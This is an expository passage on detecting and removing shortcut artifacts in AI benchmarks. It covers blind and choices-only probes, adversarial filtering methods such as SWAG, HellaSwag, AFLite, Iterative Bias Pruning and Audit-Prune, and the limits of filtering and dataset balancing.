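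Udandarao, Karthik and colleagues (2025) showed in *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing* how little the task required. Their baseline, NoSense, uses SigLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. NoSense goes through the video one frame at a time and keeps the four frames that best match the name of the object. It then compares those frames with the four places and chooses the answer whose order fits best. It discards all information about time except the order of the four frames.

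NoSense scored 98.3% on ten-minute videos and about 95% on four-hour ones. Cambrian-S, the model that Yang and colleagues developed alongside the benchmark, scored 45.0% on ten-minute videos and 40.0% on one-hour ones. NoSense still scored 75.0% on the one-hour videos when it searched with the whole question instead of the object's name, so its success did not depend on careful wording of the search.

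In a reply published with the critique, the Cambrian-S team compared NoSense to using a search function to find a phrase hidden in a long document, which does not make the document useless for testing a language model's memory. They had also intended that the model would not know the question while watching, and admitted that the paper had not made this clear. That rule would make the task harder for NoSense as published. But a program could store SigLIP's description of every frame (14,400 for a four-hour video) and run the same search once the question arrived. The benchmark would also have to limit memory to block that shortcut.

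The second task in VSI-Super is to count the distinct objects of one kind in a long video of many rooms. Cambrian-S divides the video wherever a frame differs sharply from what it predicted, counts the objects in each segment and adds up the counts. This works as long as the video never returns to the same room. Udandarao and colleagues played each ten-minute video several times in a row, which leaves the number of distinct objects unchanged. The model's score fell from 42.0% to 3.6% after two repeats and to zero after five. Its counts rose roughly in proportion to the number of repeats.

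No partial-input test would have found this, because the shortcut relies on how the designers assembled the videos. Udandarao and colleagues recommend that designers include changes that should not affect the right answer, such as revisiting a room after a long delay or altering the playback speed. The Cambrian-S team accepted the result as a known limitation and said a future version should probably include repeats.

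*Towards Spatial Supersensing in the Wild* (Gu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor from another team. It uses 442 real videos with no inserted objects or joined clips. In one task, models must put four places from a video in order, and each view is turned to a new direction to prevent simple frame matching. Chance on this task is 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 63.8%, and the other models scored about 26% or less.

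Gu and colleagues report that three models did slightly worse on the turned views than on the original ones. But all three were close to chance on both, so the comparison can't show that turning the view stops frame matching. A specialised image matcher like NoSense would be a better test.

### Whether ARC-AGI-1 required reasoning

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles designed to test abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows two to four pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Researchers had tried for years to solve it in unintended ways. *Abstract Visual Reasoning Enabled by Language* (Camposampiero, Houmard et al., 2023) describes most approaches of the time as brute-force searches through hand-designed operations.

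Li (2024) found in *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers* that an ordinary vision transformer, a common type of image network, could not learn the rules of ARC's puzzles even with plentiful training data. A designer who had used this network as a probe might have concluded that image processing alone could not solve ARC.

A year later, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* They placed each grid at random positions and sizes on a larger canvas and gave the network two-dimensional coordinates. For each new puzzle, they briefly trained the network further on that puzzle's few solved examples, including rotated and recoloured copies. The network had just 18 million parameters and was trained only on ARC data, yet it solved 54.5% of the test puzzles. A combination of several networks solved 60.4%, which matches the reported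 human average.

shash42 cites this work as showing that ARC-AGI-1 "didn't really need reasoning". Hu and colleagues conclude instead that abstraction can emerge directly from visual learning, without language. They disagree about what counts as reasoning, not about the scores. If it means working through a problem in explicit steps, over half of the puzzles evidently don't require it. If it means inferring a new rule from a few examples, the network arguably did that, since every test puzzle had a rule of its own.

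Unlike NoSense, this network is complex enough to have the intended skill, so its success doesn't show whether it used a shortcut. Testing it on the same rules expressed without a visual layout would help. A solver that had learned to infer abstract rules should still do fairly well, but one that depended on the geometry of grids should not.

### What a designer can claim after a null result

A null result supports a claim only about the probe that produced it. For example, a text-only model with seven billion parameters, trained on 4,000 of a benchmark's questions without their images, might score no more than two points above the frequency baseline on the rest. The benchmark's designer can report that score, but it doesn't show that the questions require the images or that a larger model would also fail.

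A low estimate is stronger evidence that a benchmark has few shortcuts if the same probe has been shown to find shortcuts where they exist. Trivedi and colleagues checked their test this way by training a version of XLNet that could read only one paragraph at a time. Because that model could not connect facts across paragraphs, nearly all of its score should have come from disconnected reasoning, and the test showed that it did.

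A designer can do something similar by planting an artifact in a copy of the benchmark. Suppose a blind probe scores 25% on 1,000 questions with four options, exactly as expected from guessing. The designer adds a distinctive word to the correct option in 20% of the questions and trains the probe again. If the probe learns the clue perfectly and guesses on the rest, it should score

$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.80 \times 0.25 = 0.40$$

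If the probe still scores 25%, it has missed a clue that adds 15 points, so the original null result means little. If it scores 40%, the designer can repeat the test with the word in fewer questions to find the weakest clue that the probe detects. With the word in only 2% of questions, the clue would add 1.5 points, about the size of the standard error, so a single run could easily miss it.

A probe that detects a planted word may still miss a subtler pattern. Feng and colleagues' code words were also planted, but no probe that is given only one sentence can detect them, however often they occur. The planted clue should therefore resemble the kind of shortcut the designer is worried about. For the VSI-Super recall task, a useful check would have been to include the four edited frames among the 32 that the model received. A much higher score would have shown that the original probe failed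 because its input rarely included the object, not because the task required spatial supersensing.

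## Filtering and rewriting a dataset against a probe

A designer who finds exploitable questions can remove them or replace the answer options that give them away. Either change can leave a new pattern, so most methods rerun the probe after each change and stop when the probe no longer does well. Researchers call this adversarial filtering.

### Replacing the wrong endings in SWAG

SWAG's questions ask what happens next in a video. The model reads a caption and the beginning of the next one, then chooses among four endings, one of which is usually the real caption. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, wanted to avoid the artifacts that people leave when they write wrong answers, so they had a language model write the wrong endings. Machine-written text has artifacts too. They therefore generated 1,023 endings for each caption and searched for ones that classifiers could not tell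 from the real ending:

1. Assign nine machine-written endings to each question.
2. Split the questions at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. Train classifiers on the 80% to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
4. For each question in the 20%, find assigned endings that the classifiers rate below the real one. Replace two of them with unused endings that get a higher rating.
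5. Repeat with a new random split until the classifiers' accuracy settles.

The classifier combined four simple models. It used only stylistic features, such as the length of an ending, its words and how predictable the text was. The designers reasoned that style should not reveal what happens next in a video. Over many rounds, its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance.

Crowd workers then saw the real ending with five of the surviving ones, picked the best two and marked any gibberish. The designers used the real ending as the correct answer only if it was among the two picked, which happened 73.7% of the time.

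The finished dataset had 113,000 questions. The best model at the time scored 59.2% and people scored 88%. fastText, which had labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly from the hypothesis alone, scored 29.0% on this dataset, where chance is 25%. But a stronger network that saw only the endings scored about 43%, so the designers' own baselines showed that a shortcut remained.

### HellaSwag and a stronger adversary

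BERT soon scored 86.7% on SWAG. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated why by retraining and testing BERT on versions of SWAG with information missing.

| What BERT received | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Context and endings | 86.7 |
| Endings only | 74.8 |
| Endings only, with the words in each one shuffled | 60.4 |

BERT could answer most of the questions without access to the preceding events, or even the order of the words. It had apparently learned to recognise machine-written text.

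A stronger filter alone would not have fixed this. When the researchers reran the filtering with BERT-Large as the classifier, its accuracy on endings from SWAG's language model levelled off at about 75%, because the filter could only choose from the endings generated, and BERT-Large misclassified too few of them. With endings from GPT, a better language model, accuracy fell below 30%.

HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write the endings and BERT-Large to filter them, retraining BERT-Large from its pretrained state in each round. It kept some of the video captions and added passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. On the WikiHow passages, BERT-Large's accuracy levelled off at about 35% for one-sentence endings, 40% for two sentences and 50% for three, since longer text gives a generator more chances to make a detectable mistake. HellaSwag settled on two-sentence endings, which BERT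 still often got wrong, while people answered 93.5% of the questions correctly.

After filtering, BERT scored at chance on the video captions, but people got only 60% right because some of the "wrong" endings were plausible. Workers identified these endings over several rounds and the designers replaced them, which raised human accuracy to 94%. The replacements also made the questions easier for BERT, which scored 51.7% on the captions in the final test set. Human checking can therefore undo part of the filtering, so a designer should run the probe again afterwards.

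On the finished set of 70,000 questions, BERT-Large scored 47.3% and people 95.6%. A copy of BERT-Large trained on SWAG scored only 34.6%, which suggests that it had learned SWAG's artifacts more than the task.

Zellers and colleagues also tested how well the filter would work against better models. BERT-Large, which has three times as many parameters as BERT-Base, scored 63% on WikiHow questions filtered with BERT-Base. They expected that someone would eventually solve HellaSwag, and that a new version would then be needed, built with the best generator and classifier available. The choices-only probe that Chandak and colleagues trained in 2025 reached 87% on HellaSwag, so the endings contained patterns that BERT-Large had not found.

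### Removing predictable items with AFLite

SWAG's method works only if a program can write many alternative answers. AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, removes whole items instead, so a designer can apply it to any labelled dataset. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for questions about what a word refers to. In "The trophy does not fit into the suitcase because it is too large", for example, "it" is the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" the suitcase. Crowd workers wrote the questions in pairs like this, called twins, where a small change reverses the answer.

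Twins can still contain artifacts. In one pair, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because he finds them "exciting" in one twin and "dull" in the other. A model can answer both by matching the positive word to the toy he loves and the negative word to the one he ignores. A list of suspicious words would not reveal this pattern, because both words occur once with each kind of toy in many such questions.

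AFLite looks for patterns in embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a neural network represents text. Sakaguchi and colleagues started with 53,000 questions that other workers had checked. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on 6,000 of them, discarded those and used the model to compute an embedding for each of the other 47,000. The embeddings stay fixed, so each round only has to train simple linear classifiers and not a new language model:

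```text
input: items with embeddings and labels,
       classifiers_per_round, training_size, slice_size, threshold

while the number of items > training_size:
    repeat classifiers_per_round times:
        choose training_size items at random
        train a linear classifier on their embeddings and labels
        predict the label of every other item

    for each item:
        score = correct predictions / all predictions for that item

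    select up to slice_size items with the highest scores,
        using only items with score >= threshold
    remove the selected items
    if there were fewer than slice_size of them: stop

output: the remaining items
```

For WinoGrande, each round trained 64 classifiers on 10,000 questions each and removed up to 500 questions with a score of at least 0.75. Going from 47,000 questions to the final 12,282 takes about 70 such rounds.

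This example works through one round by hand on a made-up dataset of eight items. Each item has a single number as its embedding and a label of 1 or 2. The round trains four classifiers on four items each. Each classifier averages the numbers for each label in its training items, then gives a new item the label with the nearer average.

| Training items | Average for label 1 | Average for label 2 | Correct on | Wrong on |
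|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, E, F | 1.5 | 8.5 | C, G | D, H |
| A, C, G, H | 2.0 | 4.0 | B, E, F | D |
| B, D, E, G | 5.0 | 7.5 | A, C, F | H |
| C, D, E, F | 5.5 | 8.5 | A, B | G, H |

For example, the second classifier has averages of 2 and 4, so it gives label 1 to B, whose number is 2, and label 2 to D, whose number is 8. Each item's score is its number of correct predictions.

| Item | Embedding | Label | Correct / all predictions | Score |
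|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2/2 | 1.0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2/2 | 1.0 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2/2 | 1.0 |
| D | 8 | 1 | 0/2 | 0.0 |
| E | 9 | 2 | 1/1 | 1.0 |
| F | 8 | 2 | 2/2 | 1.0 |
| G | 6 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| H | 2 | 2 | 0/3 | 0.0 |

With a threshold of 0.75 and a slice size of two, AFLite removes two of the five items that scored 1.0. More classifiers would produce fewer ties. If it removes A and E, the average number rises from 3.5 to 4.3 for label 1 and falls from 6.25 to 5.3 for label 2, so the clue is already much weaker.

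Removing all five high-scoring items at once would leave D, with label 1 and the number 8, and G and H, with label 2 and an average of 4. High numbers would then indicate label 1, the reverse of the original pattern. An item's score depends on which other items are in the dataset, so removing some items makes the remaining scores outdated. Removing a few at a time and rescoring reduces the risk of replacing one artifact with its opposite.

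Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe the ideal result that AFLite approximates. For a dataset $D$ and a minimum size $n$, it is the subset $S$ on which the classifiers have the lowest expected held-out accuracy $\mathcal{R}$:

$$\min_{S \subseteq D,\ |S| \ge n} \mathcal{R}(S), \qquad \mathcal{R}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \text{score}(i)$$

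Here $\text{score}(i)$ is the chance that a classifier trained on a random part of $S$ without item $i$ labels $i$ correctly. Finding the best subset would mean comparing exponentially many candidates. AFLite instead removes the items with the highest scores and then recalculates the scores.

### What the filter did to WinoGrande

Sakaguchi and colleagues measured how clearly the embeddings separated questions with different answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. AFLite lowered the divergence from 2.53 to 0.12. Removing questions at random left it at 2.51, and a filter based on links between single words and answers left it at 2.42.

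RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test set, compared with 94.0% for people. A version given only the text around and after the blank scored exactly 50%, so it got no usable clue from that text alone.

The 79.1% came from training on about 41,000 questions, most of which AFLite had filtered out. RoBERTa scored at chance when trained on only the 9,248 questions in the filtered training set, but 74.7% when trained on 10,234 questions from the larger set. It may have learned something about the task itself from the removed questions, or they may have made it easier to learn patterns that still work on the filtered test.

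AFLite also broke up many of the twins, because it scores each question separately. As with VQA's paired photographs, a model that ignores the difference between twins must get one wrong, but this safeguard is lost when only one twin remains. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the filtered questions lack their twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the share at just over half. A designer could avoid this by scoring and removing twins together.

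*Back to Square One* (2021) notes that it is unclear how free of artifacts the filtered dataset is, since the filter relied on linear classifiers and one model's embeddings. Later models did much better on WinoGrande, including GPT-4 at 87.5%, according to *WinoWhat* (2025), but a higher score alone can't show whether they used a shortcut.

### Testing AFLite against random removal

Le Bras and colleagues checked whether AFLite could remove an artifact they had planted. They arranged points of two classes in concentric circles, which a curved boundary can separate but a straight line cannot. They gave 75% of the points extra features that revealed the class. In the version with the widest gap between the circles, filtering lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, about chance. The accuracy of a classifier that could draw curved boundaries fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%,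 so the filter removed most of the artifact without making the intended task impossible.

They also used AFLite with RoBERTa's embeddings to reduce SNLI's training set from 550,000 examples to 92,000. For comparison, they trained the same models on 92,000 examples chosen at random.

| | All of SNLI (%) | Random subset (%) | AFLite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, both sentences | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
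| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |

Any filter that removes most of a dataset leaves a model with less to learn from, so some of the drop in accuracy is not evidence of artifacts. Removing examples at random measures this effect, which accounts for 4.3 of the 30 points that RoBERTa lost. The other 26 or so points depend on which examples AFLite removed.

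The hypothesis-only score of 48.5% is harder to interpret because the filtered dataset has a much larger share of neutral examples, so always answering "neutral" would score better than on the original. Human accuracy also fell by about 10 points, which suggests that AFLite removed some examples because they were easy rather than because they contained an artifact.

The choice of probe had a large effect. With embeddings from an older, weaker model, AFLite left 138,000 training examples, and RoBERTa scored 78.9%. Le Bras and colleagues also tried removing the most predictable examples in a single pass with one model. RoBERTa then scored 72.1%, compared with 62.6% after the full procedure at the same dataset size. Because both the number of passes and the number of classifiers changed, this comparison does not show how much rescoring alone contributed.

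### Questions written against a live model

Some designers relied on people instead. For Adversarial NLI, released in 2019, people read a premise and tried to write a hypothesis that a running model would label incorrectly. The designers collected these hypotheses in three rounds and used stronger models in the later ones. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on SNLI and then on each round's own training data, and it scored 58.5%, 48.3% and 50.1% on the three test sets, far below its 92.6% on SNLI. Dynabench, a platform that Facebook's AI researchers launched in 2020, applied the same method to other tasks, including question answering and hate speech detection.

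Writers who can see the model's answer usually discard sentences containing clues the model already uses, but clues it has not learned can remain. Namjoo and colleagues tested fourteen benchmarks with their six surface features and found less leakage in Adversarial NLI than in SNLI, though those features measure only a few kinds of clue.

### Iterative Bias Pruning

Image benchmarks have often used a simpler filter. MMStar and MMMU-Pro, for example, discarded questions that language models could answer without the image. This filter can miss patterns that a model has to learn from the benchmark itself, which is why the probe that Chandak and colleagues trained could still reach 51% on MMMU-Pro from the options alone.

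Brown and colleagues combined AFLite's loop with a probe that cannot see the images. AFLite's classifiers usually get an embedding of the whole input, so a question can score high simply because it is easy. In Iterative Bias Pruning, a high score means that the probe could answer from the text. The designer sets a removal budget, a batch size and a threshold, and the procedure is:

1. Calculate every question's bias score by cross-validation.
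2. Stop if no score is above the threshold.
3. Remove the highest-scoring batch.
4. Repeat from step 1 until the budget runs out.

The score can come from the random forest or the fine-tuned language model. With the language model, the designer can also rank questions by how much training raised their score.

Brown and colleagues judged the results by the vision-blind gap, a model's score with the video minus its score without it. They compared each filtered set with one that had the same share of questions removed at random. Removing the questions that a blind probe answers best should lower the blind score. A wider gap is stronger evidence than a lower blind score, because it means the remaining questions depend more on the video.

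On VSI-Bench, the automatic method had a modest effect. LLaVA-Video-7B, fine-tuned on 10,000 questions from the same templates, had a gap of 12.4 points on the full benchmark. The gap was still 12.4 after the method removed 19.5% of the questions, compared with 12.2 after random removal. In that run, the method ranked all the multiple-choice questions together and all the numerical ones together. When it ranked questions within each type and removed 54%, the gap widened to 14.1–14.7, compared with 12.2–12.4 for random removal.

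### VSI-Bench-Debiased

The largest improvement came from filters that Brown and colleagues wrote by hand for each question type. The filters used answer statistics, such as how close an object's size was to the average for that kind of object, or how often an option was correct. Removing 2,768 of the 5,130 questions (54%) produced VSI-Bench-Debiased.

| LLaVA-Video-7B | Original: with video / blind | Gap | Debiased: with video / blind | Gap |
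|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.7 / 25.9 | 10.8 | 31.3 / 20.3 | 11.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 57.1 / 44.7 | 12.4 | 48.7 / 32.0 | 16.7 |

Filtering lowered the fine-tuned model's blind score by 12.7 points and its score with the video by 8.4, leaving a gap of 16.7 between them. Removing a random 54% of the questions instead, ten times, gave an average gap of 12.4 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the larger gap is very unlikely to be a chance effect of having fewer questions. For Cambrian-S, the gap grew from 19.2 to 26.0 after filtering, compared with 19.4 after random removal. The gap hardly changed for several models whose blind scores were already low, including LLaVA-OneVision-7B, where it fell from 9.0 to 8.5.

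The filters also changed what the benchmark contains. The table shows five of the ten question types.

| Question type | Original questions | Remaining | Original share (%) | New share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size | 953 | 353 | 18.6 | 14.9 |
| Relative direction, easy | 217 | 212 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| Relative direction, medium | 378 | 54 | 7.4 | 2.3 |
| Relative direction, hard | 373 | 116 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
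| Room size | 288 | 200 | 5.6 | 8.5 |

A model's overall score can change simply because easy direction questions now count for more and medium ones for less. Brown and colleagues therefore released the set as a separate benchmark rather than a replacement for VSI-Bench. To check how much of a change comes from the new mix, a designer can randomly remove as many questions of each type as the filters did. Rerunning the stress test on the finished set would have shown whether the filters had created new patterns, but Brown and colleagues did not do this.

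MMMU served as a negative control because the stress test had found little in it for a model to learn. Removing the 100 questions with the largest training gains widened LLaVA-OneVision-7B's gap from 6.7 to 7.5, but 1,000 random removals of the same size produced gaps from 4.6 to 8.8, so the change isn't evidence of an improvement. The control is weak because the same model's gap had also barely changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased.

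### Audit-Prune and TruthfulQA-476

Namjoo and colleagues designed Audit-Prune for benchmarks that pair a true answer with a false one. It takes the pairs, a list of features, and a target for how well a classifier may still separate true from false answers. On TruthfulQA, it used the six surface features described earlier and a target AUC of at most 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

The algorithm scores each pair by how strongly it supports the pattern that the classifier uses:

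$$b_i = \sum_f |\beta_f|\,|\Delta z_{i,f}|\,\mathbf{1}\{\Delta z_{i,f}\,\overline{\Delta z}_f > 0\}$$

For feature $f$, $\beta_f$ is the classifier's weight and $\Delta z_{i,f}$ is the difference between the true and false answers in pair $i$, measured in standard deviations. $\overline{\Delta z}_f$ is the average of this difference over the remaining pairs. The last factor is 1 if the pair differs in the same direction as the average and 0 otherwise.

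Suppose that true answers are generally longer and contain more negations. In one pair, the true answer has 1.5 standard deviations more negation but is shorter than the false one. If the negation weight is 0.8, the pair scores 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. Length adds nothing because the difference in this pair is opposite to the general pattern.

The full procedure is:

1. Fit the classifier and calculate its cross-validated AUC, keeping both answers to a question in the same fold.
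2. If the AUC is above the target, remove the highest-scoring pair.
3. Refit the classifier, recalculate all the scores and repeat until the AUC reaches the target.
4. Go through the removed pairs and put back each one whose return keeps the AUC within the target. Repeat until no more can return.

Step 4 is useful because a pair that looked harmful at first may be harmless after others are removed. On TruthfulQA, it restored 89 pairs. The resulting dataset, TruthfulQA-476, keeps 476 of the 790 pairs. The classifier's AUC fell from 0.715 to 0.528, and its accuracy fell from 68.9% to 52.2%.

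To test whether rescoring helped, Namjoo and colleagues also calculated all the scores once and removed pairs in that fixed order. The AUC never fell below 0.583, however many pairs they removed, whereas with rescoring it reached 0.51 with 401 pairs left. The fixed order still reflected the pattern in the original dataset even after earlier removals had changed it.

The researchers then compared three ways of reducing the benchmark to 476 pairs. The AUC for the six features was 0.528 with Audit-Prune, 0.603 with AFLite and 0.715 with random removal. The random result confirms that shrinking the dataset does not by itself make it harder for the classifier. The comparison with AFLite favours Audit-Prune because Audit-Prune optimises the same measure they used to judge the outcome, while AFLite targets any pattern in the answers' embeddings.

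As with VSI-Bench-Debiased, the filter removed some kinds of question much more than others. It kept 1 of 10 questions about politics and 6 of 22 about superstitions, but all 11 that depend on the speaker's location. The ranking of 14 open models on the remaining pairs correlated at 0.915 with their ranking on the full benchmark. For random subsets of the same size, the correlation averaged 0.961 and was below 0.915 in 8% of cases. The filter therefore changed the ranking somewhat more than a typical random removal, but within the range that chance can produce.

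Finally, the researchers trained nine classifiers to recognise true answers from language models' representations of them, and tested the classifiers on the 131 questions whose false answers imitate the style of TruthfulQA's true ones. Five of the nine did significantly better when trained on TruthfulQA-476 instead of the full set. One built on SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model, improved from 42.7% to 63.4%. The six-feature classifier still got every question wrong after training on the cleaned set, probably because the slight pattern that remained pointed in the same direction.

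## Whether a filtered benchmark measures better

Filtering a benchmark almost inevitably lowers the score of the probe used to filter it, because it removes the questions that the probe answered correctly. Designers also want the remaining questions to test the intended skill better, including in models that weren't used for filtering. That is harder to achieve, and filtering can also do harm.

### Filtering against one model

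GoldenSwag, the cleaned subset of HellaSwag, shows how a filter can miss shortcuts. Models prompted with only the answer choices do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the probe that Chandak and colleagues trained scored higher. Prompting had measured what a model could guess without examples, so the patterns that a model can learn from examples remained.

The rise from 87% to 93% may be due to cleaner questions rather than new shortcuts created by filtering. GoldenSwag has fewer questions with more than one correct ending, so a good guess is more likely to be marked correct. Balepur and colleagues found that ten models given the full questions also scored six points higher on GoldenSwag, averaging 84% compared with 78% on HellaSwag.

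A filter can also fail when a stronger model takes the same test. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) used 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's official exam for appeal-court judges. Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, only the answer options for each question, in eight random orders. Ovcharov removed the questions for which the model chose the correct option at least five times, which left 8,128, and then tested other models on both the removed and the remaining questions.

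The table gives their scores without the question. Some models favour certain letters, so the middle column subtracts the score a model would get from its letter preferences alone. The last column comes from a sample of 200 removed questions.

| Model | Retained questions (%) | Points above letter preference | Removed questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 20.4 | −4.3 | 80.0 |
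| GPT-5.6 | 51.5 | +26.5 | 78.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3 | +24.0 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9 | +10.5 | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0 | +8.1 | 73.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.7 | −0.3 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2 | +0.5 | 33.7 |

Without the correction, Llama 3.1 8B would appear to guess successfully, because it answered "A" 92% of the time and "A" is correct for 29% of the retained questions.

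GPT-5.6's two scores, weighted by the sizes of the two groups, average about 60% for the whole exam. Filtering therefore lowered the model's score without the question by only about 9 points, and the filtered score is still more than 26 points above chance.

Some of that success may come from legal knowledge. Most options in this exam are complete legal statements, and a model with legal knowledge can identify a true one without seeing the question. In a question about what a child under 14 may do independently, the correct option is to "perform minor everyday transactions", while a wrong one has "various" in place of "minor". Ovcharov also checked whether two of the successful models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, had memorised the published exam. They could sometimes reproduce a hidden wrong option almost word for word, but when the question was removed, they did no better on those items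 than on others.

### Models that resemble the filter

A filter may also be unfair to models similar to the one used for filtering. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, applied AFLite to the evaluation sets of four text datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI. They repeated the filtering with embeddings from each of 18 models and scored all 18 on every filtered set.

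Almost every model fell several places in the ranking when its own embeddings had guided the filter, except the weakest models, which were already at the bottom. No model rose. The researchers saw signs of the same effect in Adversarial NLI, for which people wrote examples to fool a running model. RoBERTa-Large, the target in the second and third rounds, scored well below chance on the questions from those rounds, while most other models scored about chance.

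Strong filters also changed the ranking of the other models. Most models had scored between 80% and 90% on MultiNLI before filtering. With the strongest filter, nearly all scored between 35% and 45% and none scored higher, so a few questions could move a model several places. Phang and colleagues accept that some instability is expected when only hard questions remain.

They also found that stronger filters kept more of the examples that human labellers had disagreed about. Such examples may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Accuracy against a majority label is a poor measure for the ambiguous ones. For these, the researchers suggest collecting more labels and asking models to predict how people's answers divide.

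In these experiments, AFLite's classifiers were given the whole input. A probe given only part of it is less likely to select for ambiguity, but may still disadvantage models similar to it. In Ovcharov's experiment, models that agreed more often with Haiku when answering without the question had larger performance gaps between the removed and retained questions. The correlation was 0.89 across twelve models but only 0.58 without Llama 3.1 8B, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

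Phang and colleagues suggest combining several different models in the filter, which takes more compute and would not solve the problem of ambiguous examples. They also advise against using the filtering model's own score to measure how hard the benchmark is.

### Selecting on luck

A filter that removes every question a model got right also removes those it got right by luck. This is why, in shash42's example, one model scores 0% at launch and an equally able model then scores 70%.

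The size of this rebound depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. Let $p$ be the probability that a model of this ability answers a given question correctly, with mean $m$ and variance $v$ across all the candidate questions. If the two models' luck on each question is independent, the second model's expected score on the questions that the first one failed is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{\mathbb{E}[1-p]} = m - \frac{v}{1-m}$$

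| Candidate questions | $m$ | $v$ | First model's score after filtering (%) | Second model's expected score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every question has a 70% chance of success | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Half have a 90% chance and half 50% | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0 | 57 |
| 70% are certain successes and the rest certain failures | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the only one where the launch score describes what models of this ability can do. In the other two rows, scores would jump with the next model even if AI had made no progress. A designer can check for this effect before release by testing a second model of similar ability on the retained questions.

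Luck affects blind and choices-only filters too. Suppose a set of four-option questions contains no shortcuts and the probe guesses at random. A filter that removes every question the probe answers correctly on one attempt would discard about a quarter of them. If the probe then repeated its answers, it would score 0% on the rest, and the filter would appear to have removed shortcuts that never existed.

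Repeated trials reduce the number of sound questions discarded because of lucky guesses. Shin and colleagues discarded a video question if all three trials gave the correct answer. If the guesses are independent, that rule would discard 1.6% of the sound questions, and Ovcharov's rule of at least five correct answers out of eight would discard 2.7%.

### What the remaining questions cover

Filtering can remove every question that tests part of a skill the benchmark is supposed to measure. If a filter removes all the questions about negation because current models handle negation well, a later model that handles it badly will lose no points for it. Filters often remove some kinds of question more than others. Ovcharov's filter kept 74% of the questions on administrative law and 61% of those on general legal knowledge, a smaller imbalance than that in VSI-Bench-Debiased.

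In some cases, a designer can recover the score that a model would have had on the original benchmark. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, write a model's overall performance $R$ as a weighted sum over levels of difficulty $h$:

$$R = \sum_h p(h)\, R_h$$

Here $p(h)$ is the share of questions at level $h$, and $R_h$ is the model's average score on them. Suppose 80% of the original questions are easy and 20% are hard, and a model gets 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. Its overall score is 80%. If filtering reverses the proportions, the score falls to 50%, although the model has not changed. Weighting $R_h$ by the original proportions brings the score back to 80%.

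This correction works only if the questions left at each difficulty level are a random sample of the originals at that level. A filter that removes questions because they contain a shortcut usually breaks this condition. On VSI-Bench, for example, the filter was more likely to remove questions about objects of typical size, so the remaining questions can't represent the removed ones. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues recommend reporting a model's accuracy at each difficulty level, which is useful even when the designer can't recover the original average.

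### Whether full balancing is possible

In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue that no filter can remove every misleading pattern without also removing what a model is supposed to learn. They start with a training set of four film reviews.

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

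Each word occurs once with each label, so the set would pass the single-word test that Gardner and colleagues proposed. A model can still memorise that "very good" means positive and then misjudge "not very good". To prevent this, a designer must also balance pairs of words, for example by adding a second copy of every review with the opposite label, but then the data would contain nothing to learn. More generally, if a designer balances every combination of words up to the length of the longest text, the texts give no information about their labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether a useful intermediate level of balancing exists, and whether a filtering algorithm could find it.

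Their argument applies to patterns in the complete input. Making part of the input uninformative by itself is a more modest goal and is possible in principle. For example, Feng and colleagues planted code words that reveal the label only in combination. A designer can likewise try to make a visual question's text useless by itself while keeping the question answerable with the picture.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that full balancing is desirable. A person who is asked who the US president is names the current one unless the context suggests another year or a television series. Such default assumptions are sometimes wrong, but people need them because most conversations leave a lot unsaid. Balancing the defaults out of the training data would prevent models from learning them. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, which they want models to unlearn.

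This objection is stronger for training sets than for test sets. Leaving ordinary refrigerators out of a vision test doesn't stop a model from learning how tall refrigerators are. But a test of only unusual cases could favour a model that ignores sensible defaults, so a designer should report scores on typical and unusual cases separately. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some misleading patterns and help models generalise.

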